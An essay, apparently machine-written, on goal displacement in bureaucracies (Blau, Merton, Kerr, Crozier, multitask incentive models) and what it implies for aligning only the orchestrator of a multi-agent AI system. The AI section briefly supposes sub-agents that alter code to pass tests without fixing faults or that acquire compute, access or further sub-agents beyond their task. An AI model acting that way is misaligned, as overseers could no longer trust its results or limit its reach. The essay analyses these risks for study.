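# Goal displacement in bureaucracies with well-intentioned leaders, and what it implies for aligning only the orchestrator of an AI organization

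## What goal displacement is and why good leadership might not prevent it

Goal displacement occurs when people in an organization come to pursue a means, such as a rule or a target, in place of the purpose it should serve. The sociologist Peter Blau described a public employment office, which existed to get unemployed people into work. Managers counted the cases each interviewer handled, and interviewers responded by holding quick interviews that did the applicants little good. The psychologist Donald Campbell retells the case in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) and adds that when managers count placements instead, staff concentrate on the applicants who are easiest to place and neglect those who most need the service, a tactic known as "creaming."

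This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. An interviewer with a full waiting room and a supervisor who counts cases could reasonably conclude that the job is to get through the queue. The managers may have wanted all along to see people in work, and that possibility is troubling for anyone who hopes to fix an organization from the top. Choosing the right leaders helps a great deal if sincere leaders can usually stop goal displacement, but if they often can't, an outsider learns little about how an organization behaves from its leader's aims.

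### Goals, proxies and gaming

Goal displacement occurs when, in the classic wording, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, applied this description to officials who treat their rules as ends in themselves, and it also fits targets and budgets.

The sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished official goals from operative goals, a distinction Kerr (1995) uses in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. An official goal is the purpose that an organization's leaders announce. One of Kerr's examples is that all Americans are entitled to health care, which hardly anyone objects to because it leaves open where the money will come from and which other goals will lose out. Operative goals specify those details. A university course page, *Goals, Strategies & Effectiveness*, defines them more broadly as the ends that people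 in an organization seek through its actual operating procedures. This broader definition is useful for studying organizations because it lets one infer their goals from their decisions and rewards, regardless of their mission statements. In Blau's office, the official goal was to find work for the unemployed, but the operative goal, at least for the interviewers, was to handle cases.

Goal displacement begins when people pursue a means whether or not it still serves its purpose. Choosing a means isn't displacement in itself, because someone always has to turn a vague purpose into particular choices, as a health ministry does when it funds clinics before hospitals. A rough test is to ask what the staff would do if they learned that the means no longer helped. If they would carry on because the rule requires it or their bonus depends on it, the means has replaced the purpose as their goal.

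Very often the means is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Public agencies rely heavily on proxies. *Goal displacement* (Bohte and Meier, 2000) points out that it is difficult to judge what an agency has contributed to preventing workplace discrimination or protecting the environment, so evaluators look at outputs such as inspections and solved cases. Measuring more carefully narrows the gap between the proxy and the goal but doesn't close it. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives two practical reasons. Evaluators must build a proxy in limited time, so it can't include facts that only emerge later. For example, journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate, but they have to accept or reject it first. Evaluators also have limited resources, so a test can have only so many questions and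 a paper only so many reviewers. Once people compete on the proxy, it becomes their target, and some will find ways to raise it that its designers didn't have in mind.

Gaming means raising a measured result without the improvement it should indicate, and it need not involve lying. Creaming is hard to classify as gaming because the people placed do have jobs. But placements rise partly because staff change whom they help, and some of those people might have found work without help.

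### Why leaders have to delegate

A leader with good aims still has to rely on other people to do the work. The head of an employment service can't sit in on every interview, and wouldn't know the local employers well enough to help much. So leaders delegate tasks to units, meaning the departments, factories, hospitals or other parts of an organization that carry them out.

Austin's *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996) explains why this arrangement is hard to monitor. Neither side knows in advance what the work will require, so the employee normally agrees to act on the employer's behalf within some acceptable range rather than to perform a fixed list of actions. The employee then learns things on the job that the employer doesn't know. Discretion and local knowledge are much of what the employer is paying for, but they also make it hard to check whether the employee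 has kept to the spirit of the agreement.

Leaders ordinarily respond with rules, measures and budgets. A general rule saves the superior from issuing a new instruction for every case. It also makes officials predictable to one another and, as Merton notes, protects subordinates from a superior's arbitrary acts. Rewards tied to measures should align the employee's interests with the leader's. A unit needs a budget because it can't act on its own judgment without money and staff. A ceiling on both is also one of the few limits that headquarters can set without understanding the unit's work in detail.

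All of these tools are narrower than the purpose behind them, and the people who receive them have their own goals. Austin cites systems theorist Russell Ackoff's contrast between an organism, whose organs serve only the whole, and an organization, whose parts have their own goals. One common goal is to look good to whoever hands out the rewards.

Suppose a manager collects figures on a software project's progress only to decide when to send more help. The same figures could also be used to decide who gets a raise. Austin argues that staff know this and, unless trust is unusually high, will prepare for that use whatever the manager promises. Even a well-intentioned manager who sincerely means the promise may therefore receive figures that staff have adjusted to look better.

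Good leadership can still help. Kerr grants that some employees care about doing the job well even when nobody rewards them for it, though he describes the leader in such cases as "only a fortunate bystander." Austin is more hopeful and concludes that trust and honest intention are, in many settings, more efficient than verification. To improve measurement, Huizinga and de Bree (2025) suggest in *Balancing Between Extremes* that agencies which enforce regulations use several indicators when they specify their means, so that the means stay subordinate to the goals, but they have not tested this strategy. A sincere leader therefore has things to try, but how well they work has to be settled case by case.

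### Which leaders count, and what to ask of each case

Here, an aligned leader is one who wants to achieve the real purpose and would not settle for a good number. Calling a leader aligned does not imply approval of the purpose. Soviet planners were aligned in this sense when they wanted factories to make usable goods, and they did not want the piles of unneeded products that Campbell describes. The American officials who introduced the "body count" in Vietnam were also aligned, at least in wanting honest reporting. According to Campbell, existing estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably large, and the officials were trying to get a more conservative figure that others could verify.

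Cases in which leaders privately wanted the measured result do not count as failures of well-intentioned leadership. Kerr lists "hypocrisy" among the causes of apparently foolish reward systems and illustrates it with the election of judges. In many American jurisdictions, defense attorneys supply most of the campaign money, while the law bars prosecutors from contributing. Candidates promise to be tough on crime, but if the winners turn out to be lenient, the reward system hasn't failed, since the people who supplied the rewards may be getting what they wanted. Austin similarly distinguishes an "earnest" explanation of bad measurement, in which the manager makes a systematic error, from a "cynical" one, in which the manager also answers to somebody and exploits the measurement system too. Only the earnest kind bears on what aligned leaders can achieve. An organization with aligned leaders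 and cynical middle managers is still relevant, because those managers are among the units that the leaders have failed to keep working toward the organization's purpose.

Each case therefore raises three questions:

1. Did the top want the real purpose?
2. Did the units depart from it?
3. What happened when the top tried to correct them?

Public statements are poor evidence on the first question, since everyone endorses the official goal. Stronger evidence would be that leaders gave up a flattering statistic, or spent money and political capital to find out what produced it.

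Poor results alone don't show goal displacement. Campbell, following the sociologist Peter Rossi, observes that special social programs usually inherit problems that ordinary institutions have failed to solve, and seldom get enough money. An employment office in a town without vacancies will place few people however well its staff work. To establish displacement, one has to show that effort moved away from the purpose and toward the means.

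The third question matters most. A case where the leader never noticed the problem shows only that leaders can be ignorant. If the leader noticed and tried to fix it but failed, that is much stronger evidence that good aims at the top aren't enough, whereas success would be evidence against that claim.

By this standard, even the employment office is an incomplete case. The interviewers clearly drifted toward the count. The managers plausibly wanted people in jobs, but Campbell doesn't document this, and he describes the two measures without saying whether the same managers switched from one to the other. He takes his evidence on such indicators seriously but calls it "predominantly anecdotal." More recent work hasn't fully closed these gaps. In *Exploring the Risk of Goal Displacement in Regulatory Enforcement Agencies* (2021), Huizinga and de Bree call the research relatively limited. They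 suspect that displacement is more common in these agencies than people often assume, because there is no sound tradition of checking afterwards what enforcement achieved. This is a good reason to investigate further, but they don't estimate how often displacement happens.

### The same question about AI organizations

Here, an AI agent is a language model with an assigned role and usually some tools. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, use the term AI organization for a system of several agents that have different roles, communicate and work together toward a common goal. In many such systems, one agent, the orchestrator, receives the whole task, divides it and assigns the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. In a system for assessing loans, for instance, one sub-agent might extract data from the documents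 while another scores the applicant's credit. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a simple design in which the orchestrator can, at each step, act directly, delegate a subtask or declare the job finished. To delegate, it creates a new sub-agent by specifying its instruction, context, tools and model.

The proposal to be tested is that aligning the orchestrator is enough to keep the whole organization working toward its purpose. An aligned orchestrator makes decisions that serve what its operators really want, in the sense already given for human leaders. The proposal is attractive because developers would have only one agent to train and examine closely, instead of possibly dozens, some of which don't exist until the task is under way.

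Published designs already lean toward relying on the orchestrator for alignment. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the orchestration layer responsible for ensuring that every output meets policy and quality requirements. In *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026), the orchestrator is responsible for "strategic alignment" across all subordinate agents. It checks whether their combined decisions are acceptable to the firm and does no optimizing of its own. Even this design doesn't rely entirely on the orchestrator, since a separate legal and compliance agent checks individual actions.

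Unlike any minister or factory director, an orchestrator can write new instructions for each subordinate, decide everything the subordinate sees, and in some designs choose which model does the work. But like a human leader, it may find out about problems late. According to *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), existing methods of this kind revise the plan only after a sub-agent has finished. The paper proposes letting sub-agents trigger adjustments while they are still working. Corrections then come earlier but depend on what the sub-agents report. There is little direct evidence about how an aligned orchestrator performs with unaligned sub-agents. Shen and colleagues found that teams of agents can follow ethical guidelines less closely than a single agent does, but they built each team from copies of one model, so their experiments don't isolate this case.

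### Pursuing a proxy and accumulating resources

People tend to conflate the fear that units will pursue a proxy with the fear that they will accumulate more resources, such as money, staff or authority, than their task requires. Blau's interviewers pursued a proxy, and nothing in the story suggests that they gained a larger office by it. A department can also accumulate excess resources and still serve its purpose competently, at twice the necessary cost.

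The explanations also differ. *Analysis of Bureaucratic Behavior* (Stockfisch, 1976) summarizes a model in which bureaucrats try to maximize their budgets much as private managers try to maximize profit. The economist William Niskanen stated this model most rigorously. Kerr's explanation doesn't depend on that motive. He observes that when next year's budget depends on this year's spending, the people who award it may sincerely hope for thrift, but they reward spending.

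So evidence that a sub-agent pursues a proxy doesn't show that it accumulates resources, or vice versa. A sub-agent that alters a program to pass its tests without fixing the fault has pursued a proxy. To show accumulation, an observer would have to see it acquire or keep computing time, access or further sub-agents that its task did not need.

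## Rules that become ends in themselves

The interviewers in Blau's employment office drifted from their purpose because a supervisor counted their cases. Goal displacement can also happen without any counting. In "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940, later reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure*), Merton argued that ordinary rules can be enough to cause it if officials learn to take them seriously.

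### How devotion to rules causes failures

Merton starts from the precision, reliability and efficiency that the German sociologist Max Weber had emphasized in bureaucracies. A large organization achieves these only if its officials behave predictably, so that a claimant gets the same answer from any clerk. Merton thought written instructions alone could not make officials this predictable. They also need strong feelings about doing their duty, staying within their authority and carrying out routine work methodically.

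It is hard to instill exactly the right amount of devotion in officials. Merton compared the pressure on them to conform, which is often stronger than the work technically requires, to the "margin of safety" that engineers build into a bridge. But excess devotion, unlike a bridge's harmless extra strength, changes how officials act. They transfer it from the organization's aims to the details of the rules, and they stop thinking of the rules as serving a purpose. This causes little trouble in the cases the rule-makers foresaw. In other cases officials apply the rules anyway, and the habits that usually make the organization efficient make it fail.

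The economist Thorstein Veblen's term "trained incapacity" describes how a skill can mislead people when conditions change. In an example Merton borrows from the critic Kenneth Burke, chickens that have learned to come for food at the sound of a bell also come when the farmer rings it to slaughter them. Likewise, a well-trained official may follow the usual procedure in a case that only looks routine. Merton adds that people inside the group seldom fully realize that a rule is failing. If so, asking what staff would do if they learned that a rule no longer helped is a somewhat artificial test.

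### The pilot who had left the country

Merton's best-known example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, and citizenship required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Byrd's expedition then took him to Antarctica. He traveled on a ship flying the American flag, and the expedition's base, Little America, lay in a region that Americans had explored, occupied and claimed. The naturalization bureau nevertheless held that he had been out of the country. It said that treating Little America as American soil would mean ruling on an international question outside its authority.

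The residence rule was presumably meant to establish that applicants had really settled in the United States, and serving on an American expedition is hardly evidence against that. Merton uses the case to show what happens when officials recognize the limits of their authority too strictly and follow rules too literally. But the bureau's position is more defensible than he allows. An official who settled a territorial claim to help one deserving applicant would be making foreign policy, which few governments would want. Merton took the story from a book that quoted a 1931 newspaper report, and the passage gives the bureau's reasoning but doesn't show whether its officials had lost sight of the rule's purpose or understood it and felt bound anyway.

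A leader who wanted a better outcome for Balchen might only need to give clerks a quick way to pass unusual cases to someone with the authority to make an exception, without making the clerks themselves less rule-bound.

### Why officials hold on to the rules

Merton traces the attachment to rules to ordinary features of official employment. Officials usually expect to stay for life and rise through the grades by seniority, with regular raises and a pension. This encourages disciplined work but also makes officials timid, since someone with a secure future has a lot to lose by departing from a regulation. Promotion by seniority also removes most of the competition between colleagues, who come to feel that they share a destiny. Their loyalty to one another reduces conflict inside the office, but it can also lead them to defend their own position at the expense of the public or their elected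 superiors, for example by withholding information from a new chief.

Merton thought that pride of craft was perhaps a more important cause of this behavior than self-interest. Officials identify with their way of working and resist changes that they feel others have imposed. He saw the same pride in pickpockets, who delight in the prestigious feat of picking a left front trouser pocket despite the risk. Over time, a procedure introduced for technical reasons can acquire moral standing, so that a proposal to drop it sounds improper.

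The mechanism can therefore operate without a performance measure, a selfish official or a bad leader, and conscientious people may be more prone to it than lazy ones. Leaders can reasonably ask for reliability, and secure careers have good justifications, such as protecting officials from outside pressure. By Merton's reasoning, a sincere leader who responded to careless work with stricter discipline would widen the margin of safety and get more rigid behavior.

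### Is there a bureaucratic personality?

Merton illustrated this process but did not measure it. His essay ends with questions for other researchers, including whether bureaucracies select certain types of people or mold them.

Nextgov's *Federal employees shouldn't be slaves to rules* (2010) describes U.S. federal employees who insisted that rules required them to act in certain ways but could not point to any such rule when pressed. When the columnist asked a class of about 70 senior managers and military officers whether they had seen this too, nearly all raised a hand. The columnist attributes the attitude partly to the number of rules. Rules are supposed to set a minimum standard, but where there are many of them, employees can easily conclude that following them is the whole job. The show of hands indicates that managers are familiar with such cases, but it doesn't measure how often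 officials behave this way.

Survey researchers have mostly looked for a type of person, the "bureaucratic personality," and have found it less often than Merton's essay might suggest. In *Organizational Rules and the Bureaucratic Personality*, Bozeman and Rainey (1998) analyzed a mail survey of managers in many kinds of public and private organizations. More alienated managers tended to want more rules, as the theory predicted, but wanting more rules was also related to features of the organization, such as how many records it kept. Managers in private organizations, mostly businesses, were more likely than managers in public agencies to want more rules. DeHart-Davis, in *The Unbureaucratic Personality*, cites several studies suggesting that rule-obsessed officials are uncommon in either sector. Matheson's *In Praise of Bureaucracy?* (2007) reports that the sociologist Melvin Kohn found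 people in bureaucratic organizations to be more intellectually flexible and open to new experience than people elsewhere.

On selection, Matheson provides some evidence from the Australian Public Service, where he once worked. New staff resigned at high rates, mostly because they found the work dull, and recruits who scored high on the entrance test were more likely to leave early. Those who stayed tended to value security. Some of the rigidity that Merton attributed to training may therefore come from who stays. If so, a leader could retrain staff thoroughly and see little change.

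These findings count against a distinct personality type more than against Merton's mechanism. An open-minded person may still apply a bad rule if their career depends on it. One result from DeHart-Davis's survey of 645 employees in four Midwestern cities fits Merton's picture of the conscientious official. She expected employees who were more committed to public service to be more willing to bend rules, but they were slightly less willing. The relationship was statistically weak, and she suggests a different explanation from Merton's, that committed employees believe in treating everyone alike. If she is right, they followed the rules because the rules do help ensure equal treatment.

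### Officials who changed the rules to suit the purpose

In a case that DeHart-Davis recounts, Blau observed receptionists at a state unemployment agency. A rule set the minimum time before a jobless client could come back, but the receptionists let clients return sooner. They felt they were helping people in trouble, and their morale rose. Their immediate supervisors valued the morale, saw no harm to their own work and allowed the practice.

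This is nearly the opposite of Balchen's case, because low-ranking officials put the people a rule affected ahead of the rule itself. However, the department head saw consequences that the receptionists did not, as the earlier return dates flooded the division with clients. The receptionists also used their discretion unequally, sometimes according to race. The department head restated the original procedure and eventually took away the receptionists' discretion.

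The sociologist Harry Cohen later studied another branch of the same agency and found much worse conduct. Employment counselors there broke state law by failing to report employers who discriminated by race, and advised employers on how to discriminate without getting caught. They also secretly recorded the race of students at a high school job fair. DeHart-Davis reports that the counselors thought they were helping, in part by sparing nonwhite applicants the cab fare to interviews for jobs they would not get.

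So officials can and do adapt rules to purposes, and Merton's account at best describes a tendency. But they adapt the rules to their own understanding of what the agency is for. A leader who simply tells staff to use their judgment may get someone like a foreman DeHart-Davis interviewed, who fills potholes on streets that the city isn't supposed to maintain. The same instruction could also permit what Cohen's counselors did. The leader would have to find out how staff are using their discretion, which takes much of the monitoring that the rules were meant to avoid.

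### Who makes the rules and who accepts them

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner thought it matters a great deal where a rule comes from. In *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*, he used a case study of one industrial plant to distinguish three patterns. In a mock bureaucracy, rules exist but nobody enforces or obeys them, usually because someone outside the workplace imposed them. In a representative bureaucracy, managers enforce the rules and workers obey them because both sides think the rules make sense. In a punishment-centered bureaucracy, one side imposes rules and the other resists. Management usually imposes the rules, but workers can also force rules on reluctant managers, according to *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the book.

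The plant moved from one pattern to another when it changed managers. Under the old manager there were few rules, and supervisors rarely enforced them. The new manager, Peel, introduced new rules, formal discipline and closer supervision, and stopped letting injured workers recuperate in the sample room. Managers came to rely on sanctions and grievance procedures to uphold the growing number of rules.

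The French sociologist Michel Crozier, in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, explains why this is hard to reverse. Impersonal rules relieve some of the tension that close supervision creates, because orders seem to come from the rulebook rather than the foreman. But they also entrench the low motivation among workers that made managers want close supervision. Workers and managers both learn to bargain with the rules, since either side can offer to overlook a rule or threaten to insist on it.

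Gouldner's work suggests that a leader who wants rules applied sensibly can help by writing them with the people who will apply them. Staff who know why a rule exists can more easily notice when it doesn't fit. But Crozier complains that Gouldner accepted on inadequate evidence that bureaucracies built on expertise and consent escape these problems. Agreement inside the workplace also doesn't guarantee that a practice serves the public. Blau's receptionists and their supervisors agreed about the return dates, and some clients got worse treatment as a result.

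### Following rules for protection

Crozier studied two French organizations, which he calls the Clerical Agency and the Industrial Monopoly. He thought training explained only part of why officials cling to rules, and that rule-following is often a rational strategy. A clerk who follows instructions to the letter is less likely to be punished if something goes wrong. Colleagues of the same rank also press one another to conform, because a group bargains better when all its members treat their own part of the work as an end in itself.

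His strongest evidence is the *grève du zèle*, a form of strike that French public employees had used repeatedly, in which they slow or paralyze the work by obeying every rule exactly. This tactic works only if employees normally depart from the rules to get things done, and it suggests that they know this. That is hard to reconcile with Merton's belief that insiders seldom see where their rules fail. Research on police officers, teachers and counselors by Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno supports the same conclusion. As DeHart-Davis summarizes it, these workers bent rules for clients they considered worthy and applied them rigidly to the rest.

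Crozier also argues that many large private companies regulate work in just as much detail without producing much ritual. He attributes the difference to how people get ahead. Employees in the French agencies depended on the standing of their own group, so ritual helped them. But it holds employees back where they advance by joining other groups and showing that they understand larger goals.

If Merton is right that officials have lost sight of the purpose, explaining it and training them to recognize unusual cases should help. If Crozier is right that they are protecting themselves, explanation will achieve little because they already understand the purpose. The leader would instead have to change what happens to an official who makes a reasonable exception that turns out badly, and perhaps change who gets promoted. Both explanations may be true in the same office, but the strikes are a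 good reason to take self-protection seriously before paying for more training.

Leaders in Crozier's organizations were poorly placed to do any of this. When a rule handled a case badly, pressure grew for a more detailed and more binding rule. Decisions moved upward, away from the people who knew the facts, because a distant superior was less exposed to personal pressure from those affected. Staff used the resulting trouble to argue for more protection. Crozier defines a bureaucratic organization as one that "cannot correct its behavior by learning from its errors." Blau's department head moved in this direction when she responded to misused discretion by abolishing it. Centralizing may not even secure obedience. In DeHart-Davis's survey, city employees who had to refer more decisions upward were more willing to bend rules.

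Leaders could still impose reform from the top, but Crozier found that it tended to come late, during a crisis, and to apply to the whole organization at once, often leaving it more centralized than before. The older French ministries tried to make reform more orderly by using the *Grands Corps*, elite groups of senior officials whose separate recruitment and careers shielded them from pressure inside the departments they had to change. Crozier considered this cumbersome. He also cautioned that his model reflects the French organizations he built it from, so leaders elsewhere may find it easier to correct a bad rule without waiting for a crisis.

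## Rewards that reach only the measurable part of the work

Crozier's clerks kept to the letter of the rules partly because this protected them from punishment. Kerr argued more generally, in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, revised 1995), that people try to find out which activities bring rewards and then do those things, or at least pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Managers who complain about unmotivated staff may be rewarding one kind of behavior while hoping for another. Kerr thinks they would very likely be surprised to learn what their own firms reward.

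### The office that paid for attendance

Kerr's most detailed case is a large insurance company that wanted the staff of its group health claims division to pay surgical claims accurately. To measure accuracy, the company counted returned checks and letters of complaint from policyholders. These counts caught underpayments more reliably than overpayments, because people who are paid too much often keep quiet. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations with different benefits a patient had had. Staff could have written to ask, but the company also tracked the share of claims paid within two days. New employees in more than one section soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

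The annual raises gave staff little reason to do better work. Outstanding workers got 5 percent, but each section could name at most two of them. Nearly everyone else got 4 percent, and workers whose negligence might have got them fired elsewhere still got 3 percent. On a $20,000 salary, excellent work therefore earned $200 more than the usual raise, and terrible work earned $200 less. But anyone who was absent or late three times within six months lost the whole raise, worth $800 or $1,000. Staff responded to the larger sum, so the company got good attendance rather than the good performance it had hoped for.

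Even the attendance was partly illusory, because the company counted absences rather than days. A ten-day illness counted the same as a two-day one, so a worker in danger of a third absence could extend the second until the first was more than six months old. Younger workers usually came back once sickness benefits replaced their salary, but employees with 20 or more years of service received 90 percent of their normal salary, tax-free, while away.

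The managers apparently did want accuracy, since they tracked errors, but the staff had little reason to pursue it. Kerr doesn't describe any attempt to correct the problem, so we can't tell from this case whether a correction would have worked. As long as managers judged accuracy by complaints, bigger differences between the raises would have given staff a stronger reason to overpay. The managers needed a better measure before they could safely increase the reward for accuracy.

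### Kerr's four causes

Kerr suggests four causes for reward systems like this one, and the complaint count illustrates the one he calls fascination with an "objective" criterion. Managers like simple, countable standards. Kerr grants that these may work in the highly predictable parts of an organization, but he expects them to cause goal displacement anywhere else.

Managers also give too much weight to behavior that is easy to see. Universities hope that professors will teach well but reward them mainly for publications, which are easier to document and count for more when a professor applies for a job elsewhere. Similarly, a doctor who sends a sick person home may suffer guilt, embarrassment and a malpractice suit, while one who treats a healthy person risks much less and may gain a steady customer. Kerr also reports that in Broward County, Florida, a court-appointed psychiatrist earned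 $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of 598 proceedings that began and ended in 1993, 570 resulted in a verdict of incapacitation. The fees are perverse, but the high rate doesn't show that they swayed anyone, because people may start such proceedings mainly in clear cases.

The third cause is hypocrisy, where leaders privately want the behavior they get. Outsiders may struggle to tell it from an honest mistake because the rewards and the results look the same. How leaders respond when they learn the results is a clue, though not always a good one. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives the example of Sears, which paid its auto mechanics based on the profits from repairs that customers authorized. Mechanics misled customers into repairs they didn't need. Sears dropped the scheme in 1992, but California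 officials were preparing to close its repair business statewide, so the decision is weak evidence of what its executives had wanted.

Kerr's last cause is an emphasis on morality or equity over efficiency. American soldiers in the Second World War went home once the war was won, so obeying a dangerous order could bring that day closer. In Vietnam they went home after a fixed tour of duty, whatever happened in the war, and Kerr argues this gave them little personal reason to obey. Military leaders may have thought fixed tours fairer because they spread the danger among more people. A leader who knowingly makes that choice understands the incentives and accepts some loss of efficiency for the sake of fairness. Kerr admits he oversimplifies somewhat, and the two wars differed in many other ways that could have affected soldiers' willingness to fight.

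### Why a bonus can be worse than none

Kerr's cases suggest that leaders should reward the behavior they want, but this is hard when nobody can measure part of that behavior. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that rewarding only the measurable part can be a serious mistake, because it can be worse than offering no incentive.

Their example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill students in the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The opponents are describing the multitask problem, in which paying for the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the unmeasured part. Economists' usual models missed this problem because they treated work as a single task, so a reward could change only how hard people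 worked, not what they worked on.

In the simplest version of the model, the employer can't observe effort, only a result that depends on some of it. Employees don't mind working up to a certain point, so a fixed wage still gets some work out of them, and up to that point they will divide their time however the employer asks. Beyond it, each further hour is more unpleasant than the last. An hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. The model also assumes that the whole job is worth nothing to the employer if the employee neglects the unmeasured task.

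Suppose an employee willingly works 10 hours, spending x hours on a measured task and y hours on an unmeasured one. The leader values the result at 2√(xy), which is zero if either task gets no time. If the leader pays a fixed wage and asks for an even split, x and y are both 5 and the result is worth 2√25 = 10.

Now the leader offers a bonus of 2 for each hour of the measured task. Working beyond 10 hours costs the employee ½(x + y − 10)², so the employee chooses x and y to maximize

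2x − ½(x + y − 10)².

Time on the unmeasured task is just as tiring but earns no bonus, so the employee sets y to zero. The employee then adds hours to the measured task until the added strain of another hour equals the bonus for it, which happens when x − 10 = 2, or x = 12. The leader pays a bonus of 24 and the employee works harder than before, but the result is worth 2√(12 × 0) = 0.

| Arrangement | Measured task (hours) | Unmeasured task (hours) | Value to leader | Employee's cost | Value minus cost |
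|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, even split | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bonus of 2 on the measured task | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bonus of 1 on each task, if the leader could measure both | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

A smaller bonus wouldn't help. At a rate of 0.1, the employee would work 10.1 hours on the measured task and still none on the other. Without a bonus, the employee is happy to let the leader choose between the tasks, but even a tiny reward is enough to decide the choice. This happens even though nobody in the example cheats and the measure is perfectly accurate. The fixed wage also loses very little, since even a leader who could measure everything would gain only another 0.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, under their assumptions, the fixed wage is the best of all contracts that combine a salary with a constant bonus rate, even if the employee doesn't mind risky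 pay.

Real tasks seldom compete so completely. For tasks that compete only partly, and leaving aside chance and risk, their more general formula for the best bonus rate comes down to

b = B₁ − dB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and d is ½, the best rate is ½, half what the measured task alone would justify. If the unmeasured effort is worth 3, the rate comes out at −½, and the leader should actually discourage the measured task. Some tasks make each other easier, as when preparing a grammar lesson helps a teacher to prepare one on essay writing. Then d is negative and the leader should offer a larger bonus.

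### Do employers behave as the model predicts?

If the model is right, employers should use bonuses less where important work is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that commercial construction contracts often reward builders for finishing on time, but home remodeling contracts rarely do, even though remodeling delays are common and disruptive. They favor the explanation that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so builders can't easily finish faster by doing worse work. They also acknowledge that the reason may be that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void any deadline.

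Research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on electronics firms provides better evidence. Some of these firms sold through their own employees, some through independent representatives, and many through both. The best predictor that a firm would use its own employees was managers' difficulty in measuring each salesperson's results. This fits the model if employees typically have weaker incentives than independent sellers, as they do in fast food. Franchisees paid the company at most 10 percent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the long-term condition of a store that belongs to someone else.

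Bonuses may be uncommon for other reasons, however. In *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments*, Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz (2025) offer an explanation based on promotions and perks, which employers can grant after success and withhold after failure, with or without a bonus. So an employee on a fixed wage may still have distorted incentives. For example, a university may pay every professor the same salary but promote only those who publish.

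The record of performance pay in government also gives the skeptics some support. Frey, Homberg and Osterloh (2013) cite a review of 57 studies that concluded such pay "persistently fails to deliver its promise." These failures may not all be due to the multitask problem, since a scheme can also fail because its rewards are too small for anyone to care about, like the 1 percent differences in the claims office.

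### What makes a measure worth rewarding

Some measures are fairly safe to reward. Gibbons describes a firm that installs car windshields, where output rose after managers replaced salaries with piece rates. Staff worked harder, and faster workers came to make up more of the workforce because the new system suited them. He cautions that not all jobs are so narrow or so easy to monitor.

The economist George Baker, whose analysis Gibbons summarizes, showed that a measure can track a goal closely and still encourage the wrong effort when people are rewarded for raising it. For example, a division's earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle. But a manager whose bonus depends on this year's earnings still has a reason to neglect long-term investment, which matters to the share price. A measure is therefore better judged by whether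 the effort that raises it also advances the goal than by how closely the two have moved together in the past.

Gibbons makes this precise with two kinds of effort, a₁ and a₂. Leaving out chance, the employee's real contribution is V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and the measure is M = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. Each kind of effort costs the employee half its square. The best bonus rate on M is

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|) cos θ,

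where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the vectors (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of the lengths corrects for scale, since a measure that rises quickly with little real benefit deserves a low rate. The cosine captures alignment. It is 1 when the measure weights the two kinds of effort in the same proportions as the goal does, and 0 when rewarding the measure does nothing for the goal.

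For example, suppose that explaining ideas adds 3 per unit of effort to a student's education and drilling adds 1, while the test reverses these weights. The best bonus rate is then 6/10, or 0.6. The teacher does 0.6 units of explaining and 1.8 of drilling, and the result is worth 1.8 after subtracting the cost of effort. It would be worth 5 if the leader could reward the real contribution directly. The bonus leads the teacher to drill three times as much as they explain, when the opposite would be best, but it is still better than no bonus.

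In the earlier example, a distorted bonus destroyed everything of value. The results differ because this teacher does nothing without a bonus, and drilling doesn't make explaining more tiring. Leaders therefore have the most to lose from a distorted bonus when staff would have done the unmeasured work anyway and time spent on the measured work leaves less time for it.

### Changing the job instead of the bonus

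Leaders who can't find a good measure for some tasks can assign those tasks to separate employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two similar employees should generally give one of them the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong bonuses, and the other the remaining tasks, with weaker bonuses. In the claims office, some staff might have earned bonuses for processing straightforward claims while others, on fixed pay, looked into the ambiguous ones. This works only for tasks that employers can separate. They usually can't separate speed from quality in factory work, because the worker who controls how fast a product is made also controls how well it is made.

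Employers can also forbid activities that compete with the job. Salespeople on commission lose money when they spend the morning on personal calls, but officials on a fixed salary do not, so Holmstrom and Milgrom expect employers to restrict the officials more. On this view, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy are a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. Leaders who sensibly avoid bonuses that would distort the work may therefore end up with the rules that Merton worried about. Similarly, the economist Michael Gibbs says that when employees learn how to manipulate a measure, a firm may prefer to give them either a bonus or discretion, but not both.

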